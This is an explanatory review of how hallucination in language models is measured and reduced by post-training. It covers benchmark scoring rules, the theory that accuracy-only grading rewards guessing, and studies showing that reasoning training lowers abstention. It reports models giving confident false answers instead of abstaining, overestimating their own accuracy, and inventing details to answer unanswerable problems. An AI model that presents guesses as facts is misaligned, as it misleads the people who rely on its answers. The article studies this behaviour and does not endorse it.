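# Post-training methods for reducing hallucination in successive language model generations

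## What counts as a hallucination and how it is measured

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large models of this kind. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact, such as an invented court case or a finding credited to a real scientific paper that doesn't contain it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles when asked for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's researchers, and three different wrong dates when asked for his birthday.

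In the same piece, OpenAI writes that its latest models hallucinate less. It is hard to establish whether that holds from one generation of models to the next, and whether post-training is the reason. A model can make fewer false statements because it has learned more facts, declines to answer more often, or looks things up. A published "hallucination rate" can mix all of these effects, and two rates with the same name often count different things.

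### How developers train a model

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. As OpenAI points out, that text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent writing. It still learns many facts, but it learns rarely mentioned ones less reliably.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers train the model on worked examples of good answers and on preferences, which are judgments about which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a task, a scoring rule gives each response a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the rule rewards only correct answers, guessing has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

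Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the GPT-5 models' training and safety tests, such models learn to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Many have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Extra thinking can help with a long calculation, but it is less clear that it helps with recalling someone's birthday, which depends on whether the model learned the date in pretraining.

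An abstention is a response that declines to give a specific answer, such as "I don't know". To abstain at the right moments, a model needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right. These estimates are calibrated if they match the model's actual accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it makes at 70% confidence are true. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested calibration by asking models for a best guess with a percentage confidence and comparing the percentages with the results. They also asked models the same question 100 times to see whether more frequent answers were more often correct. The models' confidence was somewhat informative about their accuracy but consistently too high. Calibration is separate from knowledge, so a model that knows very little is still perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer 10% confidence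 and is right a tenth of the time.

### False about the world, or unfaithful to a document

When a model summarizes a document the user supplied, "hallucination" also means anything in the summary that the document does not support. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) separates factuality with respect to a given context from factuality with respect to world knowledge. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) calls the corresponding failures "in-context" and "in-parameter" hallucination. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that hold what it has learned.

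An output can be faithful to its source or factually correct without being both. If a newspaper misprints a company's $5 million loss as $3 million, a summary that gives $3 million is faithful but false. A summary that gives $5 million is true, but a grader who checks it against the article alone will mark it as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues argue that in-context hallucination is entangled with instruction-following, since the model has to restrict itself to the supplied text when told to do so. That seems right, and it means that a model could get better at recalling facts while getting worse at sticking to a document, so progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other.

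Fan and colleagues also define hallucination more narrowly than most, as output that neither the supplied documents nor the model's learned knowledge supports. This excludes bad arithmetic and errors that come from stale or skewed training data, so a model that repeats a popular myth has said something false but has not hallucinated. Outsiders generally cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, so they cannot tell directly which falsehoods it contained. In practice, testers rely on something they can check, such as a reference answer, a cited source or the supplied passage. Fan and colleagues do this too, by requiring citations.

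### One set of answers, several hallucination rates

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI. Each response is correct, wrong or an abstention. OpenAI published figures for all three outcomes for two small reasoning models, GPT-5-thinking-mini and its predecessor o4-mini, both working without web access. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

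| Measure | Calculation | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Abstentions | declined ÷ all questions | 52% | 1% |
| Error share | wrong ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Errors over attempts | wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 26 ÷ 48 ≈ 54% | 75 ÷ 99 ≈ 76% |
| Errors over non-correct responses | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 26 ÷ 78 ≈ 33% | 75 ÷ 76 ≈ 99% |
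| Net score | % correct − % wrong | −4 | −51 |

The older model is two points more accurate but does worse on every other measure of performance. Its error rate is higher by 49 points over all questions, about 22 points over attempted questions, and about 65 points over responses that were not correct. A developer could report any of these three rates as "the hallucination rate".

The three rates measure different things. The error share is the chance that a person who asks a question gets a false answer. Errors over attempts is the chance that an answer is false when the model gives one, and by that measure even the newer model was wrong more often than right. Errors over non-correct responses is how often a model gives a false answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one. This last rate is useful because it largely removes the effect of knowledge from the comparison, but it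 can mislead. A model with 95 right answers, 5 wrong ones and no abstentions has a rate of 100%, while a model with 10 right, 30 wrong and 60 abstentions has a rate of 33% despite giving six times as many false answers.

On this test, GPT-5-thinking-mini made fewer errors than o4-mini entirely because it declined to answer more often. In the table, its abstention rate is 51 percentage points higher, its error rate 49 points lower, and its rate of correct answers 2 points lower. Better knowledge therefore cannot explain the drop in errors, and neither can search, which was off.

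The exact figures vary slightly. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) lists an accuracy of 20% and a hallucination rate of 79% for o4-mini on SimpleQA, and OpenAI warns that its later comparisons use updated versions of older models. But the pattern does not depend on OpenAI's own testing. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested the same two models, calling the newer one GPT-5 Mini, on a cleaned-up subset of the questions. GPT-5 Mini answered 17.3% correctly and abstained on 59.6%, which leaves about 23% wrong. o4-mini answered 23.0% correctly and abstained on only 3.5%, which leaves 73.5% wrong.

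Some testers prefer a single score that reflects both how much a model knows and whether it abstains when unsure. Wei and colleagues use an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that were correct. It is about 30 for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 24 for o4-mini. Wei and colleagues concede that this score still rewards some guessing. Their alternative gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and minus *p* points for an error. At *p* = 1 this is the net score. At *p* = 9 a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are correct, which none of the models in their paper achieved. Any choice of *p* is a judgment about how much harm an error does, which differs between a pub quiz and a hospital.

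A long response may contain dozens of claims, so a tester can report either the share of claims that are false or the share of responses with at least one false claim. OpenAI has reported both kinds of figure. The two can differ widely for the same model. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, about a third of responses with 20 claims will contain at least one false claim.

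### What the main tests involve

**PersonQA** is OpenAI's set of questions about people, with answers drawn from publicly available facts. OpenAI reports accuracy and a hallucination rate, which it describes only as how often the model hallucinated. The system card for o3 and o4-mini doesn't give a formula for that rate or a rule about search, so comparisons with other tests may be unreliable.

**SimpleQA** has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. It includes only questions for which two people independently arrived at the same answer. A language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even if the model hedges it. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. They estimate that about 3% of the questions have faults.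 The benchmark is no longer difficult when models can search the web, and Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web access.

**SimpleQA Verified** is a 1,000-question subset of SimpleQA from Haas and colleagues at Google. They removed near-duplicates (SimpleQA has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded), corrected or dropped doubtful answers, and balanced the topics. Models answer without tools. The grades are the same as SimpleQA's, with an acceptable range for numerical answers. A response that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as an abstention.

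**AA-Omniscience** comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models work from memory, without tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that declines under that instruction might still guess for a user who gives no such instruction. A grading model sorts the responses into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*, no relation to the penalty above), incorrect (*i*) and abstained (*a*), and three measures follow:

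- Accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- Omniscience hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The Omniscience hallucination rate is therefore the measure that was 33% and 99% in the SimpleQA example, where no response could be partially correct. Jackson and colleagues called the net score the Omniscience Index, and they acknowledge the oddity that a model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it for that reason alone, so scores from 2025 and late 2026 are not comparable. The test now has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis counts accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of its overall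 index of model ability.

Tests in this field usually use hard questions. Wei and colleagues kept a SimpleQA question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong, and Haas and colleagues removed questions that all the leading models they tried could answer. An error share of 26% on such a test does not mean that a quarter of a chatbot's statements in ordinary use are false. The selection may also be unfair to the models used for filtering, although Wei and colleagues found that their questions were also hard for a rival company's models.

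**HalluHard** tests for hallucination in conversations rather than short answers. Fan and colleagues start from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. Some models are tested both with and without web search. For everything but coding, an automated judge extracts individual claims, fetches the full text of the cited sources and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails, and the hallucination rate is the share of such claims among all those the judge could extract and verify. Coding responses are scored as a whole and fail if they contain an invented software package or function.

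This standard is demanding, particularly without search, because a true claim with a bad citation counts against the model. On a little over 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether the reference was right and 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time about whether the source supported the claim.

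**Vectara's summarization test** measures only faithfulness to a document. Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, gives a model more than 7,700 articles one at a time and tells it to summarize each using only the text provided. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate covers only the articles the model summarized. Because a model could lower this rate by refusing difficult articles, Vectara also publishes an answer rate.

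**FACTS**, from Google, is four tests whose accuracy scores Cheng and colleagues average into one:

- *Parametric* has 2,104 short questions with answers in Wikipedia, all of which had defeated five openly available models. Models answer from memory. The grader also records how often they hedge and how accurate they are when they do attempt an answer.
- *Search* has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to answer. Every model uses the same search engine, so differences reflect how well it searches and reads.
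- *Grounding* supplies a document and asks for a long response based on it alone. One unsupported claim fails the entire response, and so does an answer too vague to be of use.
- *Multimodal* has about 1,500 questions about images. A response must cover the essential facts on a list that people wrote in advance and contradict none of them.

The headline FACTS score measures accuracy, so an abstention lowers it as much as an error does. There is particular reason to doubt small differences on the Grounding test. When Cheng and colleagues compared its two judge models with human ratings of 320 responses, the judges matched the humans 76% and 72% of the time.

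## Theory of why training and testing reward guessing

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience record abstentions separately from errors, but most of the best-known tests of language models give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that pretraining leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true. They argue that hallucination persists despite post-training partly because developers pick models by scores that reward guessing. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI, which posted an earlier version of the paper in September 2025.

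### Generating statements and judging them

The central theorem links generating a statement to judging whether a given statement is valid. Generating is in a sense harder, because a model that writes only true statements has in effect rejected all the false ones it could have written. Judging is a form of binary classification, which researchers have studied for decades, so they know a good deal about when it fails.

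Start with a finite set of plausible statements. Call the valid ones *V* and the errors *E*, and write |*V*| and |*E*| for how many there are of each. "I don't know" counts as valid. Now imagine a quiz in which half the items come from the training distribution, so that they are all valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this quiz without further training, since it already assigns a probability to every statement. Its answer is "valid" if that probability is above 1/|*E*| and "error" if it is not. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model:

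generation error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The generation error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. For the set of all statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, δ is the gap between the set's total probability under the model and its share of real text.

The factor of two comes from the design of the quiz, in which a model can make two kinds of mistake:

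- It can accept a false statement. Each false statement comes up in the quiz with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model generates an accepted one with probability above 1/|*E*|, which is more than twice as often.
- It can reject a true statement. True statements come up in the quiz half as often as in real text. If δ is zero, the model produces low-probability statements as often as real text contains them. At most |*V*| of those can be valid, each with probability no higher than 1/|*E*|, so nearly all the rest of that output must be false.

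A second version of the theorem covers answers to prompts. It replaces |*V*|/|*E*| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. A birthday question has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so this correction is about half a percentage point.

The theorem helps sort errors by cause. Spelling follows patterns that a good model can learn, so pretrained models rarely misspell. Other errors occur because the model is poorly suited to the task. In OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Models of this kind process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Reasoning can evidently fix errors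 of this type, but no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday that never appeared in the training data.

### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues give a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate based on the singleton rate. This is the number of singletons, facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts are singletons, the model should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

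Singletons matter because they indicate how much the model has not seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. This holds even if the model remembers every singleton perfectly. If a fifth of the examples in a large sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of the next examples drawn from the same source will be new. The model has no information about those, but a model that imitates its training text will often supply a date anyway.

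In full, for *N* training examples, and with probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the bound is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With 10,000 examples, the 1.5% term grows to about 90% and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model achieves an error rate close to the singleton rate, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

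The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, in which two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala (2023), proved a similar bound for a model that generates statements without a prompt and cannot abstain. Their example of an arbitrary fact is a sentence about someone who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Most sentences like that are false if a model makes them up, but a good predictor of text has to give them some probability because people write such sentences.

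Kalai and Vempala also identify hallucinations that their theory does not predict. Titles of books and articles tend to appear many times, on publishers' sites, in indexes and on résumés, so few of them should be singletons, yet models became notorious for inventing references. The likely cause is a limit of the model, such as too little capacity to store all the titles, and a database lookup would fix the problem. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason for a summary to contradict its source, since one could check the summary against the text. The theorems therefore apply mainly to recall from memory, and much less to the faithfulness that Vectara measures.

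The assumptions are strong, though several of them make the bound conservative. They include:

- **Clean data.** Every statement in the training text is true. Errors in real data would probably add more hallucinations.
- **Matching questions.** Users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails.
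- **Independent facts.** Each answer is random and unrelated to the others, and there is only one way to write it. Many real facts aren't like this. A model that has never seen a town's official language can usually infer it from the country.
- **Calibration.** δ is small. This is plausible after pretraining. If the model gave its high-probability group too little total probability, scaling that group up would improve its predictions, and training would normally have found so simple an improvement.

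Only the third assumption could make the bound too high. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) examined how well the bound describes real models. They found that the exact coefficients varied considerably with model type, capacity and data, so they treat the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination as qualitative. They also reduced hallucination by deliberately making models miscalibrated, concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well. These findings fit the direction of the theory but give no reason to expect a hallucination rate of exactly 20% from a commercial model.

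### Two meanings of calibration

The theorem implies that if a model makes few errors on facts it cannot learn, δ must be large. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that well-aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". This sounds strange because elsewhere, people who want reliable models ask for better calibration.

The two statements are about different things, because δ concerns how well the model predicts text, not how accurate its stated confidence is. Suppose that training documents that mention an obscure person's birthday give a date 90% of the time and say "I don't know" 10% of the time. A calibrated text predictor that has never seen this particular birthday also names a date 90% of the time, and that date is almost always wrong. Adding abstentions to the training text does not solve the problem, because the model learns how often writers admit ignorance, which has little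 to do with what the model itself is missing. An assistant that always said "I don't know" here would make no errors, but it would predict the documents badly, since it would put all its probability on a response that they contain only 10% of the time. If a user then asked how likely March 7 was, the assistant could say 1 in 365, and that stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

Post-training can therefore damage the first kind of calibration for a good reason, while the second kind, which developers can train with suitable scoring rules, remains desirable. The usual illustration, a pair of charts from OpenAI's report on the earlier model GPT-4, does not separate the two kinds well. The charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Kalai and Vempala reproduce them and read the change as consistent with a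 trade of calibration for fewer hallucinations. But the charts compare the model's confidence in options A to D with how often those options were right, so the second kind of calibration got worse.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

Under binary grading, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A model with probability *c* of answering a question correctly therefore has an expected score of *c* if it answers and zero if it abstains. Since some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, the best strategy is never to abstain.

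The gain from guessing can be tiny compared with the number of false statements it produces. A model that guesses 3,650 birthdays it does not know will get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong. A model that abstains will make no false statements and score about 10 points lower. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails to settle the question. Search will never settle some questions, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public.

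Kalai and colleagues examined how ten influential benchmarks, taken from four leaderboards, score abstention. Nine give it no credit. These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, and SWE-bench, where models repair real software and a broken repair scores the same as an admission of failure. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade conversations on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so it may also favor making something up. The sample is small, and Kalai and colleagues note that HELM, a large collection behind one of the leaderboards, includes tests on which "I don't know" is the right answer. Still, the tests that get the most attention are the relevant ones if the concern is what developers compete on.

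### The threshold rule

Suppose an abstention earns *t* points, where *t* is between 0 and 1, while a correct answer still earns one point and a wrong answer none. Answering has an expected score of *c* and abstaining earns *t*, so the model should answer only if *c* is greater than *t*.

Exams more often express the same incentive as a penalty for errors. To convert one into the other, subtract *t* from every score and divide by 1 − *t*. This leaves the best strategy unchanged:

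| Response | Reward for abstaining | Equivalent penalty for errors | Penalty version at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abstention | *t* | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −*t*/(1 − *t*) | −3 |

The penalty is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 3 at *t* = 0.75. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) If a model is 80% likely to be right, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. For the net score, where *L* = 1, the threshold is 50%.

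Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams use them. Kalai and colleagues propose two changes to how AI testers apply them. The first is to state the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The harm an error does depends on the situation. Inventing an elevator's weight limit, for example, is worse than inventing what an acronym stands for. Stating the rule lets one model do well at every confidence threshold by adjusting to the instructions, as students do, whereas a hidden penalty favors models that happen to be as cautious as the tester intended. The second change is to put open rubrics into the main benchmarks instead of building more specialized hallucination tests, which few leaderboards include.

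### The experiment with stated scoring rules

To see what open rubrics would reward, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading reasoning models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those from a consistency check, in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. The check kept the first answer if they agreed and otherwise replaced it with "I don't know".

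They ran this first with no scoring rule in the question and then with rules that set *t* at 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Each cell in the table below gives the result without the check and then with it. All figures are percentages of questions or differences between those percentages. The error shares are accuracy minus net score, so rounding may put them off by a point.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Error share, no rule stated | Net score, no rule stated | Accuracy, *t* = 0 stated | Net score, *t* = 0.5 stated |
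|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

When the question stated no rule, the check removed between a third and about two-thirds of each model's errors. It also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, because the models sometimes disagreed with themselves on questions they had first answered correctly. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14%. When the question stated the rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every threshold.

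Abstaining is pointless at *t* = 0, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check there with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points at that threshold therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy. At *t* = 0.5, the check also raised the net score when no rule was stated, so the penalty alone was enough to favor it at that threshold.

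Stating the rule did change the models' behavior. Without any check, Grok 4's net score rose from 2 to 22 when the question explained that abstaining earned half credit. Claude Opus 4.5, which by default abstained on about a third of questions, gained nine points of accuracy when told to guess. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. The threshold rule depends on a model accurately estimating its chance of being right, and these models overestimated theirs.

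Kalai and colleagues also reran the comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, and the new figures help separate what the models know from how often they abstain. With no rule stated, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, against 20.6% and 76.8% for o4-mini. When the question told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, against 20.2% and 79.3%, which reduced the gap in error rates from 56 points to under 3. GPT-5-mini therefore knew slightly more than o4-mini, and its lower accuracy by default came from declining to answer.

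GPT-5-mini also tended to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong. It was right on about 43% of the questions it attempted. Instructing it to guess lowered its abstention rate by about 62 percentage points and raised its accuracy by about 6, which suggests that it was right on only about a tenth of the questions it would otherwise have declined.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Press coverage often read the preprint as proof that hallucination cannot be fixed. Xing wrote in *Why OpenAI’s solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT* that the preprint shows hallucinations to be "mathematically inevitable". OpenAI's summary lists this claim as a misconception, on the grounds that models can abstain.

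As OpenAI says, the theorems prove that errors are unavoidable for a model that closely imitates its training text, even if that text contains some abstentions, and for a model that answers every question, because some questions have no answer it could know. A post-trained model need not be either kind. The OpenAI preprint gives a trivial example of a program that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else, but few people would want it as an assistant.

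Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, conclude that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to avoid the hallucination predicted by the 2023 theorem. They attribute hallucination instead to the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. In their setting, a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, and collecting more data does not by itself prevent this.

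Much of their conclusion follows from how they set up the problem, however. They adopt Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so a model that goes beyond its training data cannot tell true statements from false ones. Real models often can, as when they correctly judge that 572 is less than 120,523, a statement few of them have seen. The setting also has no prompts, so a model cannot decline a hard question. The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely is reasonable for arbitrary facts, and for these the result supports the same advice as the threshold rule, which is to stay with what the training data supports or abstain.

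*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, which grading practices then amplify. One such limit is computational, since no model can quickly solve every hard problem. These limits guarantee that models will lack some answers, but they lead to hallucination only if the model answers anyway instead of saying, for example, that it cannot decrypt a message.

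A better case for pessimism is that useful abstention is difficult. A model has to estimate its chance of being right, and the experiment found that leading models were overconfident. Several theoretical results cited in the OpenAI preprint also point to a trade-off between producing some invalid statements and failing to cover the full range of valid ones, for models that generalize beyond their training data. A model could therefore avoid hallucination entirely, but only by withholding more answers than most users would accept. The interesting quantity is how many answers it would have to withhold, which post-training could reduce by improving the model's estimates of when it is right.

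### Whether benchmarks caused the guessing

The proof that guessing maximizes a binary score shows what an ideal test-taker would do, but not that developers trained their models toward that ideal, or that benchmarks were the reason if they did. To connect the proof to practice, Kalai and colleagues say that developers optimize scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and training methods. That is plausible, but they offer no evidence from inside a company, such as a record of a more cautious model being rejected for its lower accuracy. Even OpenAI says in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

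A binary reward in reinforcement learning changes the model directly, whereas a public benchmark influences it only through people, who may or may not choose a model because of its score. A company can set its own training rewards regardless of leaderboards, for instance by rewarding an abstention more than an error. Public benchmarks are therefore a weaker explanation for guessing than they seem, particularly when the explanation comes mostly from researchers with ties to a company that designs its own rewards.

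Xing offers a rival explanation, arguing that users want confident answers to any question and that checking whether an answer is reliable takes extra computation. If so, companies would have commercial reasons to build models that guess even if every benchmark penalized errors. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment does take more computation, because it needs two answers and a judgment instead of one answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow open rubrics and still guess in ordinary conversation.

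GPT-5-thinking-mini is hard to reconcile with the strong form of either explanation. OpenAI released it although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor and declined to answer about half the questions. Binary benchmarks still dominated at the time, and users presumably still wanted answers. The incentives to guess may well have slowed progress, but they did not prevent a developer from training a model to decline. The *Nature* experiment cannot show how much they mattered, because it changed how testers scored finished models and did not involve training any.

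## Controlled comparisons of reasoning and hallucination

OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more often than its predecessor o1 on PersonQA, which raised the suspicion that reasoning was the cause. But companies change many things between releases, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, a blog post about the episode, points out that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also began to refuse less and hallucinate more.

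Researchers can better isolate how reasoning affects hallucination by holding more of the model fixed. Some compare a reasoning model with the model it was trained from, which measures the effect of training. Others keep the parameters fixed and switch thinking on or off, or vary how long the model thinks, which measures the effect of thinking. The two designs give different results.

### Before and after reasoning training

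In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition math problems. Three of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family and one was a Llama 3.1, and they ranged from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer earned one point, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing.

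They then tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: math word problems, competition problems with a crucial detail removed or made vague, and factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Refusals fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and test, the trained model refused 2% of the time or less. One problem described consecutive integers on a blackboard without giving enough information to identify them. A trained model assumed there were 18 of them and answered 37.

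Shi and colleagues describe the drop in refusal rate as up to 80% or more, but the models' average refusal rate before training was only between 0 and 20%. They were already answering most questions that had no answer.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on false premises, some have no known answer, and some leave out necessary information, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg. A response counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out the problem. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

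AbstentionBench compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built on: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also did worse on unanswerable math and science questions, even though their training had emphasized those subjects. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is accurate enough to detect a difference this large.

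However, both of these reasoning models are distilled, meaning that they learned to imitate a stronger model's worked examples of reasoning rather than learning from a reward. *AbstentionBench* provides better evidence on the effect of reinforcement learning through its tests of Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. Abstention mostly improved as the model learned from examples and then from preferences, but it got worse after the final stage, reinforcement learning on math and instructions with checkable answers. The pattern was the same at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The exception was problems with missing context, where abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this is because the training examples contained few such problems.

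These results concern questions that nobody could answer. For questions that do have answers, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared published reasoning models with their predecessors on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, an easier set of trivia questions. They sorted the models by how developers had trained them:

| Reasoning training | Comparisons | Change in SimpleQA accuracy (points) | Change in TriviaQA accuracy (points) |
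|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Worked examples only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that either half alone increases it, but the table supports a weaker claim. It reports only accuracy, so a model that switched from wrong answers to abstentions would show no improvement. Some of the failures are not false statements, because the models sometimes repeated themselves until they ran out of space and never answered. The groups also differ in model size and training data. For Qwen3-32B, the "before" and "after" are the same model with thinking off and on. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, treats as unsettled whether fully post-trained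 reasoning models hallucinate more.

Two other comparisons found more hallucination in reasoning models. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) tested eight reasoning models that work with images, and all eight did worse than the models they were built on across five tests of visual hallucination. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, reasoning models were better at abstaining when asked whether something existed but hallucinated substantially more on the other types of prompt.

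Together, these studies are good evidence that reasoning training on math, with no reward for abstaining, makes small open models more willing to answer questions they should decline. It is much less clear whether this applies to the largest commercial models, whose training is more varied and mostly secret. GPT-5-thinking-mini is a reasoning model, yet it abstains often.

### Adding unanswerable problems to the training

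Shi and colleagues also tested a fix, replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions on which only "I don't know" earned the point. Each cell below gives the results in percent, first for ordinary training and then for training with the replacements.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, grade-school math | Accuracy, AMC 2023 competition |
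|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
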